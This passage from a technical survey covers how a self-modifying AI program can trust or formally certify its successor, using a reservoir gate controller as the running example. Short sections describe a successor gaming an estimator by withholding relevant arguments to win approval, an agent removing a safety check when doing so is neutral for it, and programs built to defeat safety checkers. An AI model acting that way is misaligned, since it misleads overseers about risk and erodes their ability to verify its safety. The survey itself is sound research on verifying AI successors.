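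These axioms let the theory show, line by line, that everything in a proof is assertible, so it proves "whatever this theory proves is assertible". Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the conclusion is Assert(S), not S. Weaver proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the theory never proves a false arithmetical statement assertible. Consistency alone isn't enough, because if the base theory is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the new theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

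Weaver then changes the rule for acting, so that a program that proves Assert(S) may do anything it could do after proving S. This works well for a theorem-proving assistant. If the old gate program can establish that the assistant has proved "the gate can stay shut", it can infer that this is assertible and act without checking the proof itself. The rule also covers a program that proves "S is true or S is provable" without proving either half. Both halves imply Assert(S) in Weaver's system, so the program may act. A cruder rule that required a proof of S or of "S is provable" would not allow this.

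Approving an independent successor is harder. Weaver introduces an endless list of unknown numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each 1 larger than the next. The first program acts only after proving that the action makes "the goal is achieved" assertible κ₁ times over, meaning that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on, for κ₁ layers. Its successor needs to prove only κ₂ layers. If the successor acts, the theory has proved that "the goal is achieved" is assertible κ₂ times over. Everything the theory proves is assertible, which adds one layer, for a total of κ₁. The first program may therefore activate the successor, provided that it can also prove that the successor will do something.

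No ordinary whole numbers satisfy the entire list, because they would have to decrease forever without going below zero. But any finite chain of successors uses only part of the list, and ordinary numbers do satisfy that part. Weaver calls the reasoning nonstandard and doubts that the problem, as stated, has a standard solution. Weaver also assumes, without proof, that the safeguard against false statements carries over to this larger theory. Without that assumption, the goal could be assertible κ₁ times over without being achieved.

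### Small rewrites of an agent that weighs outcomes

The chocolate problem has only right and wrong answers. Fallenstein and Soares ask when their agent with a default policy and a clever component, which compares expected utilities, can approve a successor. The agent is part of the world it acts on, so rewriting its code is just another action. They show that it can justify a successor of the same design, with a new default policy and a new clever component, if its theory T proves three things:

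- The expected utility of installing the successor is the average over everything the successor might observe next, plus a term for the chance that the boundary between agent and world breaks down.
- If the successor simply followed its new default policy, the result would be at least as good as following the old one now.
- Whatever the successor's theory T′ proves is true.

Suppose the old rule for the gate is worth 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. The successor's default rule would be worth 0.91, except that there is a 1% chance that water gets into the computer, which would leave an outcome worth 0.5. The default is therefore worth 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.91, or about 0.906. The successor departs from its default only after proving in T′ that doing so is no worse, and by the last premise it is right. Installing the successor is therefore worth at least about 0.906, which is more than 0.90, so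 the old program can approve it without predicting what it will do.

This proof doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle, since T and T′ can't be the same theory, so it still needs a ladder or an endless descent of theories. The descent works only for claims of the form "this never happens", and "at least as much expected utility" is not obviously one of those. Fallenstein and Soares solve this by giving later rewards less and less weight, so that the total possible reward is finite. "The new plan is at least as good" then means that the new plan's reward so far, plus the most it could still earn, is never less than what the old plan has already earned. If the expected rewards are computable fractions, a finite calculation would expose any violation, so Fallenstein's theories can handle the claim.

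The premises about the world are the weak point. The old program has to prove in T what will probably happen after the installation, including how likely the hardware is to fail and how bad a failure would be, and no choice of logic supplies those figures.

### Logics of knowledge and belief

Ahrenbach changes the rules for □ itself. Read as a claim about belief, the third derivability condition, □S → □□S, means that an agent that believes something also believes that it believes it. Ahrenbach's two logics leave this out for both knowledge and belief. Write K for "the agent knows" and B for "the agent believes". Both logics include these principles:

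- Whatever the agent knows is true: KS → S.
- The agent believes whatever it knows, and never believes both a statement and its negation.
- The agent knows everything that the logic proves.

The stronger logic adds that the agent believes S only if its beliefs don't rule out that it knows S. The weaker one requires only that its knowledge not rule this out. Ahrenbach describes a small set of possible worlds in which the stronger logic's axioms are true but Löb's theorem fails for belief, so the ten-line proof does not work in that logic.

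A shorter argument still does. Ahrenbach insists that a realistic agent can consider sentences that refer to themselves, so let D be the sentence "the agent doesn't know D":

1. If the agent knows D, then D is true, because whatever the agent knows is true.
2. If D is true, the agent doesn't know D, because that is what D means.
3. So if the agent knew D, it wouldn't know D. Therefore it doesn't know D.
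4. But that is D, so the logic has proved D.
5. The agent knows everything that the logic proves, so it knows D, which contradicts line 3.

This is a version of the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. The contradiction doesn't depend on the condition that Ahrenbach removes, so both logics are inconsistent if they can express D. Belief alone doesn't lead to this contradiction, because beliefs may be false.

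Even without sentences like D, the logics wouldn't be enough for the old gate program to approve its successor. They let it reason that if the successor knows b is safe, then b is safe. But the successor's code shows only that the successor will act on what it proves. To conclude that the successor knows what it proves, the old program would have to assume that whatever the successor proves is true, which is the reflection principle it was missing.

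### Choosing between them

Fallenstein's endless descent requires the weakest assumptions for proving that a system will never break a limit such as 10 m. It allows unlimited rewrites and assumes little beyond ordinary arithmetic. A very high ladder of theories would work almost as well, and it can also handle goals that the system must eventually achieve. Parametric polymorphism is better if every version has to use the same theory.

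| Choice | What it preserves | What it assumes | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder of theories | Any kind of goal. The theory weakens at each rewrite. | One strongly inaccessible cardinal is enough | The number of rewrites has a limit, however high |
| Endless descent | Goals of the form "this never happens" | Peano arithmetic is sound, and ZFC has no short proof of a contradiction | Permanent safety limits |
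| Parametric polymorphism | The same theory and the same test in every version | The base theory is sound. The system can't prove that κ > 0. | Goals that count steps or updates |
| Model polymorphism in HOL | The same test in every version, within a working proof assistant | Any finite number of nested inaccessible cardinals | Updates that may change the code for replacements |
| Weaver's assertibility | The same theory, with a test that uses one layer fewer each time | The base theory is sound, and the safeguard extends to the larger theory | Theorem-proving assistants, and less securely independent successors |
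| Fallenstein and Soares's agents | At least the expected utility of the default policy | Provable claims about the world, and a ladder or descent underneath | Rewrites that keep the same overall design |
| Ahrenbach's logics | True knowledge and consistent belief | No sentence such as "the agent doesn't know this" | Describing agents that can't refer to their own knowledge |

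## Trusting a successor by probability instead of proof

All the constructions so far require the old program to prove that its successor will act well. People rarely require such proof of each other. An engineer going off shift may hand over because they are 99.9% confident that the next engineer will cope. The old gate program could likewise assign a probability to "whatever the successor does will keep the water at or below 10 m", and hand over if that probability is high enough.

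Ordinary probability theory can't supply that figure, because much of the uncertainty is about mathematics. Once the code and the world model are fixed, calculation alone settles what the successor will do for any given series of gauge readings, but the old program hasn't had time to do the calculation. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so a reasoner who obeys the laws must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating any digits.

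### Where Löb's argument breaks down

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Let □S mean "S has a probability above 95%" and try the ten-line proof again. It uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if □L, then S". At line 4, the proof combines L with □L to get S. If each of those has a probability above 95%, the probability that both are true is only guaranteed to be above 90%, and so is the probability of S. The proof then fails at line 7, which needs the assumption "if S has a probability above 95%, then S".

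Raising the threshold to 100% removes this loss, because two certainties combine into a certainty. The proof then goes through unless line 5 fails, where the agent would now infer "it is certain that L has probability 1" from "L has probability 1". The agent can therefore avoid Löb's theorem if its knowledge of its own probabilities is slightly inexact.

### A probability function that almost describes itself

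Tarski proved in the 1930s that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can define truth for its own language, because it could then form the sentence "this sentence is not true". In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. They replaced truth with a function P that gives every sentence a probability, including sentences about P. The function is coherent, meaning that it gives probability 1 to every theorem and adds up the probabilities of statements that exclude each other. It also satisfies this scheme for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

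if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

There is a sentence W that is equivalent to "P(W) < 0.3". If P(W) were below 0.3, the scheme would make P assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to W. If P(W) were above 0.3, P would assign probability 1 to W being false, so P(W) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(W) must be exactly 0.3. P then assigns probability 1 to P(W) lying between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but probability 0.3 to its being just under 0.3 and 0.7 to its being 0.3 or more.

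This works only because the inequalities are strict. If the scheme used ≤ instead of <, a and b could both be 0.3. P would then assign probability 1 to the statement that P(W) is exactly 0.3. That statement implies that W is false, so P(W) would have to be 0.

The proof that such a function exists starts with an arbitrary coherent function Q. It takes all the claims of the form "a < P(φ) < b" that are true when P is Q, and collects every coherent function that gives all those claims probability 1. A function satisfies the scheme if it belongs to its own collection. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such function exists but gives no method for finding it. No program could compute such a function, because it gives 1 to every theorem and 0 to every statement the axioms refute, and no program that always answers can separate the two.

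The scheme also falls short as a basis for self-trust because an agent that uses P can't come to believe that P obeys the scheme, though the scheme's designers can see from outside that it does. The title of an online post, *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, states most of this result, and the sentence W shows why it holds. Let C be the statement that P is coherent and obeys the scheme for all sentences and fractions. The argument that P(W) is exactly 0.3 assumed only C, so the agent can follow it too and conclude that if C is true, W is false. Since P(W) is 0.3, P(C) can be at most 0.7. Using 0.99 in place of 0.3 lowers that limit to 0.01, and fractions closer to 1 bring it as close to 0 as we like, so P(C) must be 0. The post leaves open that an agent that uses P might believe some weaker principle about P.

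P can also be wrong about what eventually happens. It assigns a 30% probability to "P(W) is below 0.3 by more than 1/n, for some whole number n", but 0 to the same claim for each particular n. An agent with beliefs like these could be fairly confident that somebody will press a button eventually, while assigning zero probability to each particular minute, which is the mistake in the procrastination paradox. The 2013 result shows that almost exact self-description is consistent, but it does not give a designer a program or a reason for the old program to trust the new one.

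### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 60 cents means a probability of 60%. Each day a slow theorem prover publishes more theorems. For example, by day n it might have published every theorem that has a proof in Peano arithmetic of at most n characters. The aim is to set sensible prices long before the proofs arrive.

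Traders are programs that test the prices by buying and selling shares. Each day, a trader uses the prices so far to choose its orders. It is efficient if the time it needs to produce its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its holdings have a possible value under each assignment of true and false that the published theorems don't yet rule out. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, and the proof appears on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day never has more than $5 at risk, and by day 1,000 it has paid $500 for shares worth $1,000.

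Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. If the theorem prover publishes "A or B", ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10, even if neither A nor B is provable on its own.

A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce such a market for any theory whose axioms a program can list. Each day, their program adds more traders from a list of all the efficient ones and gives each a budget. It combines the traders' orders as if a single firm had placed them, then searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true.

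Suitable prices exist because each trader's orders must change continuously as prices change. Suppose that for each day n there is a version of W equivalent to the claim that its own price on day n is below 30 cents. If a trader could buy whenever the price was below 30 cents and sell otherwise, no price would balance its orders. But if its orders change continuously from buying to selling, there must be a price at which it does neither. As n grows, the price of the nth version gets so close to 30 cents that no efficient trader can determine whether it is above or below.

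Several useful properties follow from this criterion. Suppose that for every hour n, the theory can prove that the successor's action in that hour is safe in the world model, but the proofs get longer so fast that the later ones would take centuries to find. If a program can write out the statements themselves quickly, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches $1. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying the statements below $1 and wait for the proofs. This holds even if the theory has no general proof that covers every hour.

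Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy's trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often produced theorems by intuition, without proof. After checking enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy began to believe later ones before verifying them. An old program could learn to trust a successor in the same way. The same property lets an inductor partly work around Gödel's second theorem. A consistent theory can prove, for each length n separately, that no proof of n characters or fewer reaches a contradiction, so the prices of these statements approach $1.

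### Trusting one's own later prices

The self-trust theorem concerns what an inductor expects of itself. Let Pₙ be its prices on day n, and P_f(n) its prices on some later day f(n). Let φₙ be a statement that a program can write out efficiently for each n, and let pₙ be a threshold such as 0.95. The theorem is:

Eₙ[ 1(φₙ) × Iₙ ] ≳ pₙ × Eₙ[ Iₙ ]

Eₙ is the inductor's expected value on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. Iₙ is 0 if the probability the inductor later gives φₙ is at or below the threshold, and rises smoothly to 1 as that probability moves slightly above it. ≳ means that the left side may fall short of the right, but only by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows. Roughly, if the threshold is 95%, the inductor already gives φₙ a probability of at least 95%, conditional on later giving it more than 95%.

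Suppose that at noon an inductor gives a 60% probability to "the gate can stay shut tonight", and expects an afternoon's calculation to be equally likely to raise this to 96% or lower it to 24%. These average to 60%, because another of the theorems requires an inductor's current probability to match the average it expects later. By the self-trust theorem, if the noon program supposes that the evening probability will be 96%, its own estimate is also at least 95%. The noon program can therefore let the evening program keep the gate shut whenever the evening probability is above 95%, and expect it to be wrong at most 5% of the times it does so, without knowing what the afternoon's calculation will be.

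This is the closest so far to the missing step □Safe(b) → Safe(b), but it allows for error. At 95%, if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in ten such nights is 40%. A designer would want a much higher threshold when the risk is a flood.

The dial has to be smooth because of sentences like V, which is equivalent to "the later price of V will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, V is false, so an inductor should not defer to its later price for V in that case. The theorem would be false if a sharp switch replaced the dial. The smooth dial lets an inductor trust its later prices in general while still accounting for the fact that they can't be right about a paradox like V.

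The theorem also covers only a single market at two different times. It therefore applies to a successor that is the same inductor with more time to calculate, but not to one with a new design. The old program would have to learn to trust a newly designed successor from its track record, as Hardy did with Ramanujan.

### What "in the limit" leaves open

All of these properties hold as n goes to infinity, and none of them limits the error on any given day. A trader can't exploit a market through finitely many bad prices, because finitely many trades bring only a finite profit. So a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its first million days of prices are replaced with nonsense. On day 900,000 it might give a 99% probability to "the gate can stay shut" during a storm without violating any of the theorems.

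Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can work out in general when the prices become reliable. Suppose a program could take any statement and any margin, and name a day after which the statement's price, if the statement is provable, stays within that margin of $1. One could then decide whether any statement is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a price that, for some margin, is too low after the named day. The price of an unprovable statement settles below $1, so one of the searches must succeed. But no program can decide which statements are provable in a theory with this much arithmetic.

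The method is also very slow and cannot focus on the questions that matter for a decision. If the water is rising, a gate program needs an estimate for tonight, but the inductor keeps working through every pattern that any efficient trader might notice. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They suggest that a small set of simple traders and approximate prices might work well in a limited field, though this would need testing.

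Logical induction therefore gives a designer an expectation that the successor will be right and a guarantee that such expectations eventually become reasonable, but it doesn't show whether they are reasonable yet.

### When an agent gains nothing by rewriting itself

Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of decisions instead of beliefs. An agent trusts its later self if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to change what that later self will do. They look for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility trusts its later self in this way.

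Some agents would clearly choose to change how they make decisions. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. An agent that decides only after seeing heads will refuse, because paying can then only lose it money. Before the toss, though, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10). An agent that expects to refuse would therefore rewrite itself before the toss if it could.

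Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this motive. The agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it saw anything, so it pays the $10 without needing to rewrite itself. In one version, the agent chooses a whole policy, meaning its response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves rewriting itself, if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves. This is because for any policy with rewriting, there is one without it that produces the same behavior and is therefore worth the same.

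They don't find this satisfying, because the agent has worked out every future response in advance, contrary to the Vingean principle.

The other version chooses each action separately, when it has to act. This is more realistic but can go wrong when decisions need to be coordinated. Suppose an agent has to press a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red the other time, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green only $2. It therefore presses red, although it would earn more by rewriting itself to press green both times.

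The main theorem excludes such cases by assumption, and its proof can be followed at the reservoir. Suppose that at noon the program could rewrite itself so that it will open the gate if the gauge reads 6.9 m at one o'clock. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is worth 0.93. The best combination of a noon action and a response to that reading is worth 0.95. The argument that the program should leave itself alone has five steps:

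1. Rewriting itself is worth exactly as much as only pretending to, if the program would open the gate at that reading anyway. Demski and colleagues call this assumption Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. That combination of actions is worth no more than the best one, 0.95.
3. Suppose the program leaves the one o'clock response to a calculation that looks for the best combination. By an assumption called Faith in Joint Argmax, it expects this to be worth at least 0.95.
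4. By the assumption of Action Coordination, the program is certain that its ordinary decision rule will pick the same response as that calculation.
5. By the assumption of Knowledge of Decision Procedure, it is certain that it will follow its ordinary rule.

Leaving the later decision alone is therefore worth at least 0.95, and the rewrite gains nothing. The program did not need to predict which response it would choose at one o'clock, so the argument satisfies the Vingean principle, at least formally.

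The argument depends most on the assumption in step 3. Suppose the program thinks its one o'clock self might miscalculate, so leaving the decision to it is worth only 0.92. Forcing the gate open is worth 0.93, so a sensible program would rewrite itself. The assumption rules this out. Demski and colleagues concede that the assumption is strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

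A further assumption limits each rewrite to changing one response to one observation and doesn't let a rewrite trigger another, so the theorem doesn't cover replacing the whole gate program. Demski and colleagues expect that this restriction can be loosened considerably, though perhaps not removed. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was a good one, because it never reaches a point when it has seen all the consequences.

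The theorem also shows only that the agent does not *strictly* prefer to rewrite itself. It does not rule out the agent removing a safety check when doing so would make no difference to its expected utility. The agent has no reason to change its later decisions if it already believes they will be as good as possible, but the designer has to assume that it believes this.

The theorem also needs expectations about the agent's own expectations, and neither kind of self-describing probability supplies them satisfactorily. The 2013 function is uncomputable. Logical inductors can be computed, but an updateless agent acts on commitments it would have made at the start, when an inductor's probabilities can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues outline a repair, based on unpublished work by Sam Eisenstat, that reinterprets changes in an inductor's probabilities as ordinary updates on evidence.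 They conjecture, but do not prove, that this repair and some further conditions would be enough for a better theorem.

### Estimates that new arguments can overturn

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, look for a kind of argument that is weaker than a proof but stronger than a guess. Mathematicians often estimate what they can't prove by treating two facts as unrelated until somebody finds a connection. For example, a random number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are unrelated, both hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2 up to N, and infinitely many overall. Known connections between the two facts, such as that x + 2 is odd whenever x is, raise the estimate by about 30%.

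The same reasoning gives probability 1 that there are infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The estimate was reasonable before anyone noticed this, but it was completely wrong despite its probability of 1.

Christiano and colleagues want a program, a heuristic estimator, that does this systematically. Unlike a proof checker, it would take a quantity and any number of arguments about it, and always return a best guess. They list six properties it should have:

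- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and similarly for multiples.
- If somebody proves that a quantity is at least 0, an argument based on the proof keeps the estimate at or above 0.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

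Simple candidates fail, such as taking the midpoint between a quantity's proven lower and upper bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. The midpoint rule then gives ½ for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B), so its estimates add up to 2, even though the four products always add up to 1. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties.

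An estimator might be able to trust itself even though a theory can't. Self-trust could mean that its estimate of the difference between X and its own later estimate of X is always zero. Löb's theorem doesn't directly rule this out, because it stops a consistent theory from proving that all its conclusions are true, and this kind of self-trust doesn't require that. But none of the six properties requires self-trust, and without a working estimator it is hard to say whether it is compatible with them.

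Even an estimator that trusted itself would need more protection from its successor than a proof checker does, because a valid proof stays valid whatever the successor leaves out. Christiano and colleagues expect that, with any estimator, a valid argument will sometimes make the estimate worse. A successor that wanted approval could therefore choose which arguments to submit. Suppose that in the world model a violent storm and a jammed gate each have a 1 in 1,000 chance on any given day. From those two figures alone, the estimator would put the chance of both on the same day at 1 in a million. If storms wash branches into the gate and jam it one time in ten, the right figure is 1 in 10,000. The successor could get the lower estimate by not mentioning the branches, without submitting any false arguments.

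## What no fixed set of axioms can certify

Designers who worry that a successor will choose its arguments selectively might go back to requiring a proof, but this would exclude some safe successors. For any consistent theory of the usual kind, there are programs that never do harm although the theory can't prove it. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 build on this fact, and how much each rules out depends on its definitions.

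### A claim about every run

To keep the weather out of it for now, suppose the gate has a maintenance command, LOCK, that shuts it for good, and the specification is that the program never sends LOCK. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, give such requirements a standard form. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, given the input x, has broken the specification within s steps. Anybody can settle a claim of this kind by running P for s steps. Safety is then the statement:

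Safe(P): for every input x and every number of steps s, Viol(P, x, s) is false

At the reservoir, x is a series of gauge readings. A single series that leads to LOCK refutes Safe(P), but no number of harmless runs establishes it, because a program that sends LOCK in its 8,761st hour passes a year-long test. Establishing Safe(P) takes an argument that covers every run at once, such as an invariant. Logicians call a statement of this form Π₁ and its negation Σ₁. A single example is enough to establish a Σ₁ statement. "This statement has a proof in T" is also Σ₁, since the proof is the example.

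### Why no procedure can sort all programs

It follows from a theorem that Alan Turing published in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program M, whether M ever stops. A procedure that sorted all programs into safe and unsafe ones would do exactly that:

1. Take any program M that needs no input. Write a gate program, P_M, that opens the gate and leaves it open while it runs M internally. Nothing that M does reaches the gate.
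2. If M ever stops, P_M sends LOCK.
3. P_M is therefore safe exactly when M runs for ever.
4. A procedure that gave the right verdict on every P_M would also determine which programs stop, and no procedure can.

Kang and Kim state the two assumptions behind this. At least one program must break the specification, and running another program first must neither break it nor prevent a later breach. The second assumption fails if, for example, a timer wipes the controller's memory every hour. The question may then be decidable.

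The result still holds when a capable AI system guides the search. Suppose a model proposes inputs that might make a program misbehave, a checker runs the program on each one, and the search declares the program safe if it finds nothing by some deadline. Kang and Kim prove that, however good the model is and however the deadline is chosen, this search wrongly declares infinitely many unsafe programs safe. If there were only finitely many such errors, adding a list of them to the search would give a procedure that correctly decides whether any program is safe, and no such procedure can exist.

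Real computers have finite memory, so in principle somebody could examine every state, but a controller with one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, far too many to examine in practice. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows that there is no general shortcut. Suppose a checker has to predict whether a program will send LOCK within its first T steps. The program can run the checker on its own text and, if the prediction comes early enough, do the opposite. A checker that is always right must therefore spend roughly T steps on some programs, about as long as running them would take. Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers against programs written this way, and only the one that simulated the program for all T steps was ever right.

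### Programs that contradict their checker

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use the same trick without a time limit. They define three properties of an AI system that answers questions about programs:

- It is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- A group of people trust it if they all assume that it is accurate.
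- It is human-level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving that problem too.

They prove that no system can have all three. In the safety version, let Contrary be a gate program that runs the system on Contrary's own text. If the system answers "safe", Contrary sends LOCK. Otherwise it opens the gate and stops. An accurate system can't answer "safe", because that would make the answer wrong. So Contrary never sends LOCK, and anyone who assumes the system is accurate can prove Contrary safe, but the system itself can only answer "don't know". This version also assumes that the system always finishes and doesn't send LOCK itself.

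The proof is correct, but "human-level" is much more demanding here than in ordinary usage. A system that outperformed everybody in every profession would still fall short because of one program written about it. People do better on this problem only because Contrary consults the system and not them. If Contrary consulted an engineer instead, the engineer couldn't truthfully answer "safe". The people's proof also assumes that the system is accurate. If it isn't, the system may answer "safe", and Contrary will then lock the gate.

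Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to systems that need only be calibrated, with probabilities correct to within 0.25. For any such system that always finishes, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%, but the system never gives an answer about it. They accept that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

Pérez-Acle uses the trick to prove that no checkable rulebook covers every safe program and no unsafe ones. A checkable rulebook is a finite text with a checking program that always finishes, and it covers a program if some certificate for that program passes the check. Certificates can be any length, so "T proves that P is safe" counts as a rulebook.

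For any rulebook that certifies only safe programs, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that it doesn't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and sends LOCK, which is unsafe, if it finds one. It never finds one, because the rulebook would then have certified an unsafe program. The program therefore never sends LOCK, so it is safe. It is longer than the rulebook's checker by only a fixed amount, which was less than 950 characters in tests with four checkers.

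A rulebook of *unsafe* programs can be complete, because a run that ends in LOCK certifies that a program is unsafe. Some other requirements have no complete rulebook, either for the programs that meet them or for those that don't. If every alarm must eventually get an answer, a finite record can't show that a program fails, because an unanswered alarm may still get an answer later, or that it succeeds, because the next alarm may go unanswered. If a published report must read the same whichever of two secret memos the program holds, two reports that match so far may differ later, and a report that seems to have stopped early may only be slow. Pérez-Acle's general criterion is that a rulebook can cover all the programs that meet a requirement on visible behaviour only if a finite record is enough to show that a program meets it, as it is for "signs the log before it first moves the gate".

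The rule "never send LOCK" is easy to write down, but it is impossible to certify every program that obeys it, including those written to defeat the rulebook. Such programs rarely arise by chance. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, leaving aside those whose safety remained unknown. Running each for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one. But a successor isn't a random program, and the rare cases matter more if a search has selected it for getting past the checker.

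### Records too complex to describe briefly

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, uses it to look for a limit on certifying single actions. Here x is a record of one input to an AI system, its output and the policy in force, and C(x) means that the output complies with the policy. Let T be a sound theory whose theorems a program can list. Hasan's theorem is that for all sufficiently large n, T proves no statement of the form:

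C(x) and K(x) > n

Suppose T proved, for some specific string x, that the shortest program that prints x is longer than n bits, where n is 1 billion. A program could search T's proofs until it found one that proves a statement of this form, then print the string in that statement. Apart from a fixed part, the program would need only the number n, which takes about 30 bits. Unless the fixed part is enormous, the program would be far shorter than a billion bits, which contradicts the statement it found.

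This argument never uses C(x). It would work just as well for "K(x) > n" alone, a theorem Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It therefore doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no such theory can certify all the compliant records above any given complexity. Suppose a record complies if it begins with a 0. Half of all records do, which satisfies Hasan's assumption that at least a fixed share of the possible records comply, and most of those have high complexity. T can still prove from the first digit that each one complies. It can't prove that the record is complex, but certifying compliance doesn't require that. Similarly, a year of gauge readings contains noise that no short program could reproduce, yet a checker can go through all 8,760 hours and confirm that the gate was open whenever the reading exceeded 7 m.

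Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output instead of relying on a universal verifier. This is sensible, but the theorem is a poor argument for it. If the theory couldn't prove that an output complied, there would be no proof to attach.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

When a program can rewrite itself, Turing's problem also applies to its next version. Suppose a gate program stores the text of another program M, keeps the gate open, and does nothing else until its first rewrite. We can easily prove that this version never sends LOCK. It then rewrites itself as P_M, which runs M and sends LOCK if M stops. The new version is safe exactly when M runs forever. So no procedure can determine in every case whether the next version will be safe, even if we already have a proof that the current version is.

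Adding a second AI system to supervise the first, or a third to supervise the second, doesn't help, because the systems together are still one procedure.

A system that keeps changing can still have a proof of permanent safety. The result rules out a procedure that gives the right verdict on every rewrite of every program, but such a system doesn't need one, because it may reject a safe rewrite that it can't prove safe. The reservoir program can change its threshold any number of times, to any value up to 7.8 m, and a single argument covers all these versions. Programs that use Fallenstein's endless descent of theories can also keep approving successors for ever.

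### Building only what comes with a proof

None of these theorems prevents designers from proving that a particular program is safe, or from building only programs they have proved safe. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accept that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. But designers can start with a finite set of operations they have proved aligned, and a program can list the aligned systems built from them. They therefore want the architecture to guarantee alignment, rather than have people test for it in a finished model. They would also require every model to stop after finitely many steps.

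Pérez-Acle gives the exact condition for this to work. A gatekeeper must accept certain programs and must never accept an unsafe one, so it needs a checkable list that includes all the required programs and no unsafe ones. The list may include any other safe programs. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, already works this way, admitting the programs it can prove safe and rejecting the rest.

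The loss of capability is harder to assess. Pérez-Acle tested a very crude list, of machines that contain no forbidden command, against every possible machine with three, four or five states. The list included 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. Better methods leave out far fewer safe programs. Pérez-Acle ran every program of one to four instructions and certified 98.2% of them as safe or unsafe.

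Counting programs is a poor measure of capability, though, because many different programs do the same thing. If its checker is accurate, Contrary only ever opens the gate and stops. A program with a single instruction could do the same, and its proof would be obvious.

For a rule like "never send LOCK", this is true in general. We can put any program P inside a guard that passes on all its commands except LOCK. The guarded program provably never sends LOCK. If P was safe anyway, the guarded version does everything P does, only slightly more slowly. Requiring a proof therefore sacrifices almost no capability, even when there is no proof that P itself is safe. Kang and Kim caution that a guard works only if every route to the outside passes through it.

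The loss is greater when harm comes long after the action that caused it. For example, a guard on the water level would follow a fixed rule and open the gate above 7.8 m, which wastes water whenever the successor has correctly predicted a dry week. To avoid this loss, the guard must either check each of the successor's proofs or rely on its reasoning without checking it.

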